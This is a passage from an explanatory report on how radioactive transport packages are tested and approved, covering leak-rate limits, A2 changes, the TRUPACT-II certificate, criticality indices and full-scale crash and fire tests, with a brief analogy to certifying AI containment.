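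Engineers next convert the liquid leak rate into an equivalent gas leak rate. They usually treat the leak as a single narrow, straight tube and calculate how fast a test gas would flow through it, allowing for differences in pressure, temperature and viscosity. They then choose a test sensitive enough to detect that flow. Soap bubbles can reveal larger leaks, while a helium detector can find much smaller ones.

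Gas leak rates are measured in pascal cubic metres per second (Pa·m³/s), which combine the volume of escaping gas with its pressure. The permitted rate ranges from about 1 Pa·m³/s to less than 10⁻¹⁰, depending on the contents. In practice, under IAEA guidance, a package counts as leaktight if a test with a sensitivity of 10⁻⁸ Pa·m³/s, at a pressure difference of about one atmosphere, finds no leak. At that rate, one cubic centimetre of gas would take nearly four months to escape. Powders are easier to contain, and even the finest is unlikely to get through a seal that has passed a helium test at 10⁻⁶ Pa·m³/s.

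The calculation also works in reverse. An engineer who knows how tightly an existing package seals can work out how much of a different material it could hold without exceeding the release limit.

### What happens when A2 changes

Because the release limits are multiples of A2, a new A2 value changes how much a package may leak, even if the package itself stays the same. The hourly limits for four radionuclides show the effect of the 2025 edition:

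| Radionuclide | Hourly limit with the 2018 A2 (kBq) | Hourly limit with the 2025 A2 (kBq) |
|---|---|---|
| Caesium-137 | 600 | 500 |
| Americium-241 | 1 | 2 |
| Actinium-225 | 6 | 0.7 |
| Lead-212 | 200 | 0.9 |

A design that only just met the old limit for lead-212 would now leak more than 200 times too much. The same design would be allowed to leak twice as much americium-241 as before. The change matters less for a package that has passed the leaktight test, because that test does not normally need to be more sensitive when A2 falls.

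A new A2 can also change which tests a package must survive. Under the 2018 edition, a light drum holding 1.5 TBq of americium-241 powder, about 12 grams, contained 1,500 A2 and had to survive the crush test. The same amount is now 750 A2, below the test's threshold of 1,000 A2, so the drum faces the 9 m drop instead. The test changed because the IAEA lowered its estimate of the dose the same powder could cause.

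These changes will affect new designs first. Packagings built to a design that an authority approved under the 2018 edition can stay in use without meeting all the new design requirements. Manufacturers can keep making them until the end of 2035. After that, existing ones can stay in use only if every country concerned approves the design.

Krypton-85, a radioactive gas in used fuel, shows how a change in A2 could have unintentionally weakened a release limit. Until 2025, a Type B package could release 10 A2 of krypton-85 in the week after the accident tests, instead of the usual A2. WG A1/A2 traced the factor of ten to the 1973 edition, which applied it, without explanation, only to Type B(M) packages. The 1985 edition extended it to all Type B packages. The IAEA later argued that the ordinary limit was too strict compared with safety standards at nuclear power stations, and pointed out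 that breathing in a noble gas has a different effect from breathing in radioactive dust.

A more detailed justification came in 2012. The A2 of krypton-85 was then 10 TBq, so the limit was 100 TBq. The IAEA estimated that a release of this size would give a person a skin dose of 11 mSv at 100 metres and 180 mSv at 15 metres. Both were below the 500 mSv that the Q system allows for skin, although someone closer to the package could receive more.

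The 2025 edition doubled the A2 of krypton-85 to 20 TBq. Under the old limit of 10 A2, the permitted release would have risen to 200 TBq and the estimated skin dose at 15 metres to about 360 mSv, which is still below 500 mSv but with much less margin. The working group had not reassessed the factor of ten, which was outside its remit. It recommended replacing "10 A2" with the 100 TBq that the IAEA had already studied, and the 2025 edition does so. The limit for krypton-85 is now five times its A2 and, unlike the limit for every other radionuclide, no longer changes with A2.

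## How far approval is independent of the contents

Approval depends more on a package's contents as the load becomes more dangerous. The tests are nearly the same for all loads, and a Type A package usually needs no certificate. For Type B and Type C packages, however, the authority approves the container together with a list of permitted contents. This complicates the case for certifying AI containment in advance, because the most dangerous models most need strong containment, and by analogy its approval would depend most on the model inside.

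### Generic tests and realistic dummy loads

The 9 m drop test for a Type B package uses the same kind of target whether the package carries cobalt sources or used fuel. A few tests apply only above a certain activity, but the thresholds are set as multiples of A2, without reference to particular materials.

The contents still affect how a laboratory tests a package. The IAEA requires dummy contents to resemble the expected range of radioactive contents as closely as practicable. A heavy load can strike the lid from inside when the package lands, and loose powder behaves differently from a metal rod. A designer who wants approval for several kinds of load must test with dummies that represent all of them, or show why one dummy is sufficient.

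### Type A: the consignor keeps the evidence

A consignor can use most Type A packages without asking an authority to approve the design, but must have documents showing that the design meets the requirements and produce them if the authority asks. The same system covers excepted and industrial packages. The main exceptions are packages containing more than small amounts of fissile material or at least 0.1 kg of uranium hexafluoride, which need a certificate.

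Self-certification is tolerable here because the A1 or A2 limit still caps the harm if the consignor's evidence turns out to be wrong.

A Type A design is not completely independent of its contents. Before each shipment, someone must check that the package holds only the radionuclides specified for the design, in the specified physical and chemical form. Only excepted packages are exempt from this check. The IAEA doesn't limit how broad the specification can be, but other requirements do. Tritium emits such weak beta radiation that any drum wall stops it. Unshielded, 0.4 TBq of cobalt-60 gives well over 100 mSv per hour at 1 metre, while the usual limit at the surface of a package is 2 mSv per hour. A plain steel drum could therefore work as a Type A package for tritium but not for cobalt-60.

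The higher A1 limit for special form material relies on the capsule staying intact, so the authority in the capsule's country of origin must certify its design. Shipping a 2 TBq caesium-137 capsule in a Type A package therefore reverses the usual arrangement, because the authority has approved the form of the contents and left the container to the consignor.

### Why the contents matter for stronger packages

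An application to approve a Type B or Type C design must describe the radioactive contents in detail, including their physical and chemical states and the radiation they emit, because the certificate covers only those contents.

A2 is a useful measure of the harm from a leak, but it doesn't capture every way a package can fail or injure people. Even a package that leaks nothing can give people a dose through its walls. The designer must therefore show that the shielding is adequate for the largest load the package is designed to hold, both in routine transport and after the accident tests. The type of radiation matters as well as the amount. Lead works well against gamma rays but poorly against neutrons, which call for materials rich in hydrogen, so a lead cask built for caesium could be a bad choice for a neutron source with the same activity in multiples of A2.

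Decay heat is another problem, because too much of it can deform fuel rods, melt shielding or speed up corrosion. A Type B package must still contain and shield its load if left unattended for a week in sunshine at 38°C. One A2 of caesium-137 produces about 35 times as much heat as one A2 of americium-241, so a package limited to 40 watts could hold about 22,000 A2 of americium but only about 600 A2 of caesium.

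Radiation also breaks down water, plastics and other materials in the load. This process, called radiolysis, can release hydrogen, which raises the pressure and may form an explosive mixture with air. A dry metal source produces almost no gas, while the same activity mixed with wet rags or plastic gloves can produce a lot. The designer therefore has to know what else is in the package besides the radionuclides, and sometimes how long the journey will last.

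The packaging must also be chemically compatible with its contents. Some solvents make rubber seals swell, and acids can attack them. A test with sand in place of the real load wouldn't reveal either problem.

### Criticality is a separate calculation

A2 is least useful for preventing a chain reaction. Whether one can start depends on the mass and shape of the fissile material, its surroundings, and any substances, such as water, that slow neutrons. One A2 of plutonium-239 weighs less than half a gram, so a limit of 100,000 A2 would allow about 44 kg in one package, several times the amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

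The IAEA requires one calculation for a single package and another for a group. For the single package, engineers normally assume that water has leaked into every empty space and that at least 20 cm of water surrounds the package and reflects neutrons back into it. The package must stay subcritical even after the accident tests, meaning that no chain reaction can sustain itself.

For a group of packages, engineers look for a number N that meets two conditions. Five times N packages must stay subcritical after the tests for normal conditions, and twice N must stay subcritical after the accident tests. If the two conditions give different values of N, the smaller one determines the criticality safety index (CSI):

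CSI = 50/N

Suppose 150 packages would be safe after the normal tests and 50 after the accident tests. The first condition gives an N of 30 and the second gives 25. The smaller value applies, so the CSI is 50/25 = 2. Consignors add up the CSIs of all packages on a vehicle. With 25 of these packages the total reaches 50, and a larger load normally needs approval from every country concerned.

Engineers often don't know the exact composition of a load. The IAEA tells them to give each unknown property the value that would bring the package closest to a chain reaction. For used fuel, they can either assume the most reactive composition the fuel had at any time in the reactor, or use a cautious estimate and confirm it with a measurement before shipment.

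### What one certificate allows

The TRUPACT-II is an American Type B package for waste contaminated with plutonium and other elements heavier than uranium. It is a steel cylinder about 2.4 m wide and 3.1 m high, with a 25 cm layer of foam to absorb impacts and keep out heat. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues the certificate, and the Department of Energy (DOE) holds it. The design's mark, USA/9218/B(U)F-96, identifies the country, design and package type, and the F stands for fissile material.

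The current version of the NRC's *Certificate of Compliance for Radioactive Material Packages* dates from August 2025 and is the 29th revision. Its main limits on the contents are:

| Property | Limit |
|---|---|
| Form | Dewatered, solid or solidified waste, with no more than 1% liquid by volume |
| Chemistry | No explosives, corrosives or compressed gases; no more than 1% by weight of radioactive material that ignites in air |
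| Mass | 3.3 tonnes, including inner containers |
| Activity | 100,000 A2 |
| Heat | 40 watts in total, with further limits for each inner container |
| Fissile material | Depends on the inner container; for example, the equivalent of 200 g of plutonium-239 in a pipe overpack and 380 g in a criticality control overpack |
| Gas | No flammable mixtures |
| Shipping period | 60 days at most, and 5 or 10 days for some waste that produces more heat |

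Only one of these limits is a multiple of A2, and for plutonium-239 another limit is stricter. A TRUPACT-II can carry 14 criticality control overpacks, each holding 380 g of plutonium-239, or 5.3 kg in all. That is about 12,000 A2, an eighth of the activity limit.

The waste must also be in one of ten approved kinds of inner container, and the certificate refers to a separate manual for detailed loading rules. But the certificate doesn't list individual drums of waste, so DOE can ship a drum filled after the NRC approved the design, provided the drum meets all the limits. In that sense, even a Type B approval can come before anyone chooses a particular load.

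The conditions can be as specific as the 5-day limit, which applies to a category of waste from plutonium work at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The limit includes one day for loading, two for a drive that normally takes about nine hours, one for unloading and one as a safety margin. The allowed rate of hydrogen production in each container depends on that total.

### Adding a new kind of contents

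The criticality control overpack is a 55-gallon (208-litre) drum with a sealed length of steel pipe in the middle, held in place by plywood. On 30 April 2012, a DOE contractor applied to add it to the TRUPACT-II's certificate so that the package could carry waste with more fissile material. The contractor supplemented the application three times, and the NRC approved it on 19 June 2013, nearly 14 months after it was filed.

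The review in the NRC's *Revision 21 of Certificate of Compliance (CoC) No. 9218* (2013) covered changes to the seals, the containment system and the general shielding analysis as well as the strength of the new drum, so the new contents don't account for all of the delay.

Testers heated the drum above 93°C for the drop tests so that its materials would crush more easily. They dropped it on its end and on its side, with extra weight to represent neighbouring drums and without the protection of a TRUPACT-II. The steel pipe container showed no visible damage, and no tracer dye escaped from it.

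The contractor relied on an older full-scale fire test instead of burning another TRUPACT-II. In that test, the package held 14 drums of concrete and sand weighing 227 kg each, while the new drums weigh at most 159 kg. Engineers calculated how hot the new drums would get and found that the seals would stay within their temperature limits. Because the 40-watt limit for the whole package stayed the same, the NRC accepted that the new drums would not change the existing limits on gas and pressure.

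NRC staff were less satisfied with the shielding analysis, which at first assumed the radioactive material would stay in the centre of its container during normal transport. The contractor calculated what would happen if the material moved, and agreed to a 10% safety margin when setting the allowable activity.

The criticality analysis left the smallest numerical margin. The contractor modelled 380 g of pure plutonium-239 in each drum, mixed with water, plastic and a little beryllium. It assumed 25% plastic by volume, although the real waste typically had less than 14%. It also assumed damaged packages stacked two high in an infinite array and ignored the steel of the outer drums, which would have absorbed some neutrons.

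The highest calculated neutron multiplication factor was 0.9357, only 0.002 below the limit of 0.9377 for this analysis. A factor of 1 would mean a self-sustaining chain reaction, so the distance between the limit and 1 provides further protection, as do the pessimistic assumptions. NRC staff repeated the calculation with newer software and got reasonably similar results.

The experimental evidence was weaker for beryllium, a metal that reflects neutrons. The contractor compared its method with 196 experiments, but only one suitable experiment included beryllium, and none combined it with plutonium under the relevant conditions. The certificate limits beryllium in these drums to 1% by weight, so any error should have a limited effect.

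Other changes need much less work. The 2025 revision of the TRUPACT-II certificate took about three months. It covered a weld, other small changes to the drawings and the name of a new contractor. But even a small correction to the listed contents needs an amendment. In March 2026, DOE staff received a request to clarify which heat values in the certificate for another package, the Model 9516, were typical and which were maximums.

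Long reviews still happen. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report* for Framatome's Model 51032-2 package covers an application from September 2025 that the company was still supplementing in July 2026. Periods like this include the time an applicant takes to answer questions, so they don't show how quickly an authority could approve a complete application.

### Bounding contents

Much of the TRUPACT-II analysis used bounding contents, which are real or hypothetical loads at least as demanding as anything the package will carry. If the package is safe with the bounding load, the authority can approve a range of less demanding ones.

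The bounding load can differ from one hazard to the next. For the fire test, it was drums filled with concrete and sand. For shielding, engineers used cobalt-60 to represent gamma emitters and californium-252 to represent neutron emitters. For pressure, they assumed a 60-day journey, although most shipments take three to five days. No real shipment would combine all of these.

Authorities recover some independence from the contents by using pessimistic assumptions, but these reduce the amount a package may carry. Applicants therefore often return with a more detailed analysis of a narrower set of contents. The method works only if engineers know which properties matter and which value of each is the worst.

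Bounding arguments need checking even for properties as simple as weight. In 2013 the NRC accepted that the new drum needed no further analysis for normal conditions, partly because an approved 6-inch pipe overpack was at least as heavy. But the current certificate lists a maximum weight of 328 pounds for that overpack and 350 pounds for the new drum. The discrepancy probably made no difference to safety, because the NRC also found that the accident tests were severe enough to cover any damage from normal transport.

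### Who has to approve the design

Fissile contents can change who has to approve a package, as well as the analysis it needs. Even a B(U) or Type C design needs approval from every country on the route, not just its country of origin, if the package holds more than small amounts of fissile material. Approval isn't needed from countries that an aircraft flies over without a scheduled stop.

Each additional country can either validate the original certificate or issue its own. In an IAEA example, a package that Austria approved first and Switzerland second carries both marks, A/132/B(M)F and CH/28/B(M)F.

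A B(M) package also needs approval for the shipment itself if its contents exceed 1,000 TBq or 3,000 times A1 or A2, whichever is lower. The application must state the contents, the type of vehicle and the probable route. A country can waive shipment approval when it approves the design.

A package for international shipments can need certificates from two U.S. agencies. For the NAC-LWT cask, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Certificate USA/9225/B(U)F-96, Revision 66* covers imports and exports. It has no contents list of its own and refers instead to revision 76 of the NRC's certificate. The NRC has since issued revision 77, so anything new in it would presumably need an updated Department of Transportation certificate before it could cross a border.

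### Special arrangements

When a load can't practicably meet the ordinary rules, an authority can approve its transport under a special arrangement, for one consignment or a planned series. The applicant must explain which requirements the shipment can't meet and why, and propose measures to compensate. Overall safety must be at least as high as if the shipment had met every requirement, and every country concerned must agree.

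The certificate for a special arrangement specifies the contents and the compensating measures. It can also restrict the route and vehicle and require emergency arrangements. The authorities judge a particular load and the plan for moving it, rather than approving a container in advance.

### How older designs lose their approval

Every design certificate has an expiry date, which for the TRUPACT-II is 30 September 2029. A package can stay in service past that date if the decision on renewal is late. The certificate for the Model 9516, which carries plutonium heat sources, passed its expiry date on 31 January 2025, but American rules kept it valid while DOE considered a renewal application.

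A design can also lose its standing because the rules have changed. The 2025 edition of the IAEA regulations treats certified designs according to the edition under which an authority approved them:

| Edition | New packagings | Existing packagings |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Manufacturers may not start any more | Every country concerned must approve the design |
| 1996 to 2012 | Manufacturers may start new ones until the end of 2028 | Since the end of 2025, every country concerned must approve the design |

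A B(U) design from 2012 that once needed approval only from its country of origin may therefore now need approval from several countries. Designs approved only under editions before 1985 must meet the current rules in full.

Some packages, including most Type A packages, have no certificate. If they meet only the 1985 rules, consignors may use them until 31 December 2035, provided they were made before 2004. Certified packagings from the same period have no final date, as long as the countries concerned continue to approve them.

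The new edition also requires every application for package approval to explain how the design takes ageing into account, according to WNTI. Previously, only applications for packages that would be stored before shipment had to do this. When an authority renews approval of an older design under the transitional rules, the certificate must state which current requirements the package doesn't meet.

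## How the tests compare with real accidents and failures

A Type B certificate shows that a design can pass the accident tests, but that only protects people if real accidents are no worse than the tests. Researchers have checked this with staged crashes, computer models and studies of past accidents, mostly for casks that carry used fuel. Their results strongly support the 9 m drop test, but support the 30-minute fire test less strongly. They provide much less evidence about everyday faults, such as a bolt that works loose.

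### Where the drop and the fire came from

The accident tests date from the early 1960s. According to the National Academies' *Going the Distance?* (2006), the IAEA based the tests on the data available at the time, which covered typical impacts, such as drops from cranes and vehicle collisions, and fires fed by spilled fuel. Nobody had worked out the worst accident a package could suffer, so the tests do not necessarily match the most extreme conditions on a road or railway.

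American rules were an important model. The Interstate Commerce Commission introduced the first comprehensive set for common carriers in 1947 and 1948, based on a draft by a National Research Council subcommittee.

Pope (2004), in *Historical Background of the Development of Various Requirements in the International Regulations*, noted that people often ask why the IAEA chose these particular tests. In 2010, the IAEA began to compile the reasons in one document. Pope, Bajwa and colleagues (2013), in *Developing the Historical Technical Basis for the Material and Package Classification*, describe a draft of more than 300 pages. Consultants had searched the IAEA's archives for papers that experts had long sought. The draft also traces how the IAEA's classification of material changed from nine classes based more on physical characteristics than on radioactivity to the present classes, which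 depend more on radioactivity.

The IAEA added other tests later. Pope and Wille's *Historical Background* traces the crush test to discussions that began in the late 1970s. In 1993 the IAEA published *The Air Transport of Radioactive Material in Large Quantities*, its first comprehensive text on a single mode of transport, which prepared the way for the Type C package and its harsher tests.

### Why a slow drop can do more damage than a fast crash

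The 48 km/h impact in the 9 m drop is well below the normal speed of a truck or train, but the rigid target compensates for the lower speed. Hitting it deforms a package about as much as a head-on collision with an identical package moving at the same speed.

A 1986 experiment described by the National Academies measured the effect of the target. Researchers struck four surfaces at 48 km/h with a 2.5-tonne steel cylinder resembling a used-fuel cask. Strain is the change in length as a fraction of the original length, given here in parts per million.

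| Target | Depth of penetration | Maximum strain in the cylinder |
|---|---|---|
| Soil | 48 cm | 90 |
| Concrete highway | 10 cm | 400 |
| Concrete runway | 0.6 cm | 500 |
| Unyielding target | 0 | 3,500 |

Only the impact on the unyielding target permanently deformed the cylinder. It produced seven times the strain of the runway impact and almost 40 times that of the soil impact.

Sandia Laboratories, an American government research centre, had already made the same comparison in 1975, when its engineers dropped two obsolete casks from a helicopter 610 m above hard prairie in New Mexico. Jefferson and Yoshimura (1977), in *Crash Testing of Nuclear Fuel Shipping Containers*, report that one 3-tonne cask landed at 396 km/h and buried itself 2.4 m deep without measurable deformation. It hit the ground with nearly 70 times the energy it would have had in a 9 m drop. Yet when Oak Ridge National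 Laboratory dropped an identical cask 9 m onto an unyielding surface, its lead shielding slumped and welds in its outer shell failed, although it would still have kept its contents inside.

The second cask, which weighed 7.4 tonnes, had superficial damage and a 2 cm shift in its lead, but nobody tested a matching cask in the 9 m drop. The direct comparison therefore covers only one small, simple design. British engineers also dropped two Type B designs from a helicopter in 1986 to simulate a fall from an aircraft. *Helicopter drop testing of Type B packages in the UK* (Vaughan and Farrington, 2007) concludes that the containment vessels would have held all their contents.

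### The American crash tests of 1977

Sandia next staged four crashes with complete trucks, trailers and railway equipment to find out whether calculations and one-eighth-scale models could predict the damage. *High-speed impact and fire test of a spent fuel rail cask system* states that the tests were not meant to prove or disprove the regulations.

Sandia used retired casks because new ones cost between $500,000 and $3.5 million at the time. It added balsa-wood impact limiters to the truck cask for the barrier tests to make it more like current designs. The concrete barrier weighed 626 tonnes and had more than 1,500 tonnes of earth behind it.

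| Date | Crash | Speed | Damage to the cask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 January 1977 | Truck with a 20.5-tonne cask into the barrier | 98 km/h | Superficial; no leak |
| 16 March 1977 | The same cask on another truck into the barrier | 135 km/h | Front end bulged; about 100 ml of water seeped out |
| 24 April 1977 | 109-tonne locomotive into a 23-tonne cask on a trailer | 131 km/h | Two dents about 2.6 cm deep; small leak under pressure |
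| 27 September 1977 | Railcar with a cask of more than 60 tonnes into the barrier | 131 km/h | Damaged cooling fins; no leak |

In the first crash, the truck crumpled and slowed the cask to about half its original speed before the impact limiter hit the wreckage. The second crash had almost twice the energy, and the truck could not absorb enough of it. The impact shortened the cask by about 6 cm and buckled some of the unused fuel rods inside, but did not break their metal cladding. In the third, the locomotive threw the cask about 46 m, and it tumbled another 15 m.

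Before the second crash, engineers had calculated that the front of the cask would bulge, the lid bolts would hold and a little fluid might seep out. All three happened. However, the engineers had not tested a scale model of the whole truck at that speed.

Crashes like these would also be rare. Jefferson and Yoshimura assumed 3,500 truck shipments a year, each of 3,200 km, and estimated that a truck would hit a massive barrier at 100 km/h once every 70 years and at 130 km/h about once every 1,000 years. They estimated that a locomotive would hit a cask at 130 km/h less than once every 4,500 years.

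Sandia then put the crashed rail cask in a pool of burning fuel. It withstood 90 minutes, three times the required duration. At about 100 minutes, its outer shell cracked and some of the lead shielding escaped. *Environmental impact of accidents involving radioactive material shipping systems* attributes the crack to poor quality control when the cask was made in the early 1960s, and says modern standards would prevent the fault. The crack shows that a manufacturing defect can undermine a design that appears sound. It is not evidence that the regulatory test is too weak, because this fire was much more severe than the one the test requires.

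### The British train crash of 1984

The Central Electricity Generating Board, which ran power stations in England and Wales, spent four years testing its casks for used fuel from Magnox reactors, an early British type. Each cask was a thick steel box weighing about 48 tonnes when loaded. The board's engineers started with calculations and scale models, then dropped full-size casks and finally staged a train crash.

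The engineers considered three accidents for the crash test: a fall of 20 m, an impact with a bridge or tunnel at more than 72 km/h, and a train striking a derailed cask. Members of the public often raised the third, and model tests showed that it would damage the lid closure most. To stage it, the engineers laid a railcar on its side across the track, with the cask attached, and aligned the locomotive with the joint between the lid and the body.

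On 17 July 1984, a 140-tonne locomotive pulling three coaches hit the cask at 160 km/h on live television. The damage was superficial. The pressure inside fell slightly, by an amount equivalent to losing half a litre of water.

The cask's body had already been through two full-size 9 m drops, and the engineers had fitted a new lid for the crash. The peak force was 75 million newtons in the drops and 29 million in the crash. In one drop, water sprayed from the lid joint for about a fiftieth of a second, and the cask lost perhaps a few litres. The engineers calculated that this water would have contained less than 5% of the radioactivity the IAEA allows after the accident tests.

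This is the clearest evidence that the drop test covers serious collisions, because the same cask body went through both. It also shows that casks can pass the test and still leak a little. The National Academies point out that American casks for commercial used fuel now contain inert gas instead of water, and gas carries less contamination out through a leaking seal.

### What the risk studies found

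Engineers can stage only a few crashes, so regulators use computer studies to cover thousands of possible accidents. These studies combine the chance of an accident, its possible speed and fire, the cask's response and the dose to people nearby.

An early comparison, the Modal Study of 1987, used accident records to build event trees, which are branching diagrams with a probability on each branch. About 99.4% of truck accidents and 99.7% of rail accidents stayed within the conditions of the regulatory tests. Fewer than 0.001% of the truck accidents and 0.012% of the rail accidents would release more radioactive material than the regulations allow. The computer codes could not model the most extreme accidents, so the study extrapolated from less severe ones.

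The NRC's *Reexamination of Spent Fuel Shipment Risk Estimates*, published in 2000 as NUREG/CR-6672, used better models and four generic cask designs, two for trucks and two for railways. Sandia's engineers calculated what would happen if each cask hit an unyielding surface at four speeds between 48 and 193 km/h. They assumed the impact limiters were already fully crushed and could absorb no energy. No impact broke through a cask wall. The truck casks' seals held at every speed except possibly the highest, but the rail casks' seals could leak at 97 km/h in some orientations.

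For fires, the same study calculated how long a cask could burn before its rubber-like seals reached 350°C, the temperature at which they degrade quickly:

| Flame temperature | Shortest time, for a truck cask | Longest time, for a rail cask |
|---|---|---|
| 800°C | Just over 1 hour | Almost 2.5 hours |
| 1,000°C | About 36 minutes | About 1 hour 24 minutes |

The seals would last at least twice the required 30 minutes at the regulatory temperature, but at 1,000°C those on one truck cask would last only about six minutes longer than required.

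The NRC's *Spent Fuel Transportation Risk Assessment* (NUREG-2125, 2014) replaced the generic designs with casks that the NRC had certified. It also used newer accident and population data and covered 16 truck and 16 rail routes. Ammerman, Weiner and colleagues (2013) summarize the results under the same title. If a shipment had an accident, the chance of a release would be about one in a billion. No truck accident and no fire in the study led to a release. Only a lead-shielded rail cask without a welded inner canister could leak, and only in seven kinds of exceptionally severe accident.

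The worst of these releases would give the most exposed person an estimated 1.6 sieverts. The researchers conclude that this would not cause an early death, but it is more than enough to cause radiation sickness if received all at once. The collective dose, the sum of everyone's doses, was 2.18 person-sieverts. The NRC had estimated a worst case of 110 person-sieverts in 1977 and 9,000 in 2000.

The estimates differ by a factor of several thousand, which shows how heavily they depend on their assumptions. Ammerman and colleagues attribute the latest decrease to using the actual fuel being shipped, a smaller release fraction and an improved dispersion model. These are good reasons to trust the newer figure more, but experience cannot confirm it, because regulators would have to observe about a billion accidents to expect a single release.

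The probability also applies only to shipments that comply with the regulations, so it does not cover a cask with the wrong contents or a badly fitted lid. The National Academies similarly limit their confidence to packages designed, made, used and maintained under current standards.

For compliant shipments, accidents contribute little to the total risk. According to an NRC notice, the risk from a release is several orders of magnitude lower than the risk from radiation passing through the cask wall, which is itself a small fraction of the risk from natural background radiation. On truck routes, people at truck stops where the cask was parked received 56% of the public's collective dose. After an accident, the most likely source of exposure is an undamaged cask that stays at the scene until it can be moved. The study assumed this would take ten hours.

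### Fires that last for hours

In July 2001, a freight train derailed in the Howard Street tunnel in Baltimore, and a tank car carrying more than 100,000 litres of tripropylene, a flammable liquid, caught fire. The train carried no radioactive material, but the accident raised the question of whether the 30-minute fire test for packages is long enough.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American government laboratory, simulated the most severe part of the fire, about the first three hours. It estimated that temperatures peaked at about 1,000°C in the flames and 800°C at the tunnel walls, and averaged 500°C in the hot gas nearby. The liquid burned for between 3 and 12 hours. Investigators who examined metal from the railcars concluded that gas near the source had been above 800°C for more than half an hour.

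NRC staff then calculated what would have happened to a Holtec HI-STAR rail cask. They modelled it 20 m from the fire, the minimum separation American rules would have required, and then 5 m away. They assumed that the highest temperatures had lasted for 150 hours, far longer than the real fire. At 20 m, the fuel cladding took about 166 hours to reach its regulatory limit of 570°C, and at 5 m it took 37 hours. The staff concluded that in both cases the welded canister inside the cask would have stayed intact and nothing would have escaped.

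Marvin Resnikoff, a consultant, objected that the analysis used a two-dimensional model that left out the bolts and seals of the outer lid. The National Academies agreed that more detail would have been useful but doubted it would change the result, since the welded canister held.

That reply depends on the cask having a canister. In 2005, the NRC drafted an analysis of two casks without one, the TN-68 and the NAC-LWT, at 20 m from a seven-hour fire. In both, the seals exceeded their rated temperature, so a leak was possible. The NRC's draft estimate was a release of less than one A2, all of it loose contamination from the outside of the fuel rods. This would be within the limit for the accident tests, even though the fire was much longer than the one in the tests.

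Two other fires may have been worse. In December 1984, ten tank cars of petrol derailed in the Summit tunnel near Manchester in England and burned for about four days. A British government analysis found that conditions had exceeded those of the regulatory fire and that a cask's seals might have failed. In response, Britain banned trains carrying used fuel from passing trains with flammable cargo in tunnels. The Modal Study reached a similar conclusion about a 1982 derailment at Livingston, Louisiana, where plastics and petroleum products burned for several days. Whether a cask there released any of its contents would have depended on its position in the train.

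The National Academies therefore judged the IAEA's standards adequate for most credible accidents, but possibly not for very long fires that engulf the package. They asked the NRC to study more of these fires with a representative set of casks. If changes proved necessary, they preferred to keep used fuel away from flammable cargo, because redesigning and retesting casks would cost more.

In a reply also called *Going the Distance?*, the NRC defended its existing design rules as highly protective. Its 2014 study supports this, since none of the fires it examined caused a release. The best protection against a fire lasting days is still the British approach of using the timetable to make such a fire less likely near a cask.

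### Computer models and full-scale tests

The NRC can certify a cask without a full-size test. Critics have long considered this a weakness, including the state of Nevada, where the US government planned to bury used fuel at Yucca Mountain. At a National Academies meeting covered by the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, environmentalists and local officials argued that full-scale crash and fire tests were the best proof of durability, while industry representatives and some scientists thought the tests were expensive and would add almost no new information.

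A small model may not behave like the full-size package. A weld in thin steel cools differently from one in thick steel and can have different properties. Bolts in the right metal may not be available at a smaller size. Cracks are a particular problem because their absolute size largely determines whether they spread, so a model that shrinks everything else in proportion may not fail in the same way as the original.

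In the British and American crash programmes, scale models and calculations predicted the behaviour of full-size casks reasonably well. The British engineers added that a model must represent every important feature accurately. The American casks were already obsolete in 1977, so the crashes are better evidence for these methods than for any particular cask in use today.

The NRC tried to fill that gap with its Package Performance Study, which began in 1999. Staff first proposed dropping certified casks onto an unyielding surface at 120 km/h and then exposing them to a fire for more than 30 minutes. In 2005, after years of public meetings, the commissioners chose a different test, in which a train travelling at 97 km/h would hit a rail cask at a simulated crossing and a half-hour fire would follow.

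The crash never took place; the NRC decided against it in 2010. *Full Scale Accident Testing in Support of Spent Nuclear Fuel Transportation* gives the high cost as one reason and links the other to the proposed Yucca Mountain repository. In 2012, a presidential commission on nuclear waste recommended reviving the study with a full-scale rail cask to build public trust.

Other countries have tested large casks. In September 2004, Germany's Federal Institute for Materials Research and Testing ran two 9 m drop tests of full-size casks near Berlin, one with a 180-tonne rail cask.

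Some critics wanted casks tested until they failed. Nevada suggested that the NRC weigh the costs and benefits of destroying a randomly chosen production cask. NRC staff objected that nobody agreed on what counted as failure and that the result would apply to only one design. The National Academies also opposed destructive tests. They argued that any cask will break under a large enough load and will usually leak long before it is destroyed, so the breaking point reveals little about leaks in real accidents.

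They did support full-scale tests under regulatory or credible accident conditions, as a check on models and a demonstration for the public. This position is more convincing than either side's. A single crash test covers one speed, one angle and one cask, but a model that has correctly predicted the result can be used for many more. Picking the cask at random from a production line could also reveal manufacturing faults that a carefully made prototype might not have, whether or not the test destroyed the cask.

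Older models can also become less reliable when the fuel inside a cask changes, even if the cask stays the same. The Modal Study assumed used fuel that had produced 33,000 megawatt-days of heat per tonne. By 2006, typical figures were 50,000 to 60,000. Fuel that stays longer in a reactor can have more brittle cladding, which may break more easily in a crash.

### Sabotage

The tests represent accidents, but an attacker can choose a weapon, a place and a weak point. A cask that survives a collision with a train might still be vulnerable to explosives. The 1984 British programme left out explosions because its engineers considered accidental ones too unlikely, but that reasoning does not apply to a deliberate attack.

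There is not enough public evidence to determine how well casks would resist a deliberate attack. Much of the research is classified, and the US government withdrew some unclassified reports after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The National Academies did not examine the security of shipments and recommended that someone else do so, so their favourable judgement of the tests applies only to accidents.

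### What goes wrong without a crash

The crash tests and risk studies cover the most dangerous loads in the most severe accidents. Most radioactive packages are much weaker than the ones that carry those loads, and they face more ordinary problems, such as a wrong label, a loose lid or poor maintenance.

National records of these problems are hard to compare. France expects companies to report significant departures from the transport rules, even if nothing leaks and nobody receives a dose. American carriers report events such as spills, breakage and fires to the Department of Transportation, while recipients notify the NRC or a state regulator if radiation or surface contamination exceeds the limits. The United Kingdom has its own criteria. A wrongly labelled carton may count as an event in one country but not another. The percentage of events caused by loading, closure, labelling or maintenance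 also depends partly on what each authority asks companies to report.

The record is clearer on accidents more severe than the tests, at least for used fuel. Industry representatives told the National Academies that decades of shipments worldwide had produced no significant package failure. Critics replied that American experience was limited and that a national repository would require far more shipments. The record is good evidence that such severe accidents are rare, but weaker evidence of how casks would behave in one, because none of the extreme crashes and fires in the American reconstructions involved used fuel.

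Protection can fail on an ordinary journey. In late December 2001, the Swedish company Studsvik sent a package of iridium-192, a strong gamma emitter used in industrial radiography, to a manufacturer in Louisiana. When it arrived in early January 2002, radiation outside the package was far above the limit. Investigators found that inner containers had come open and that some of the iridium had moved to where the shielding was less effective.

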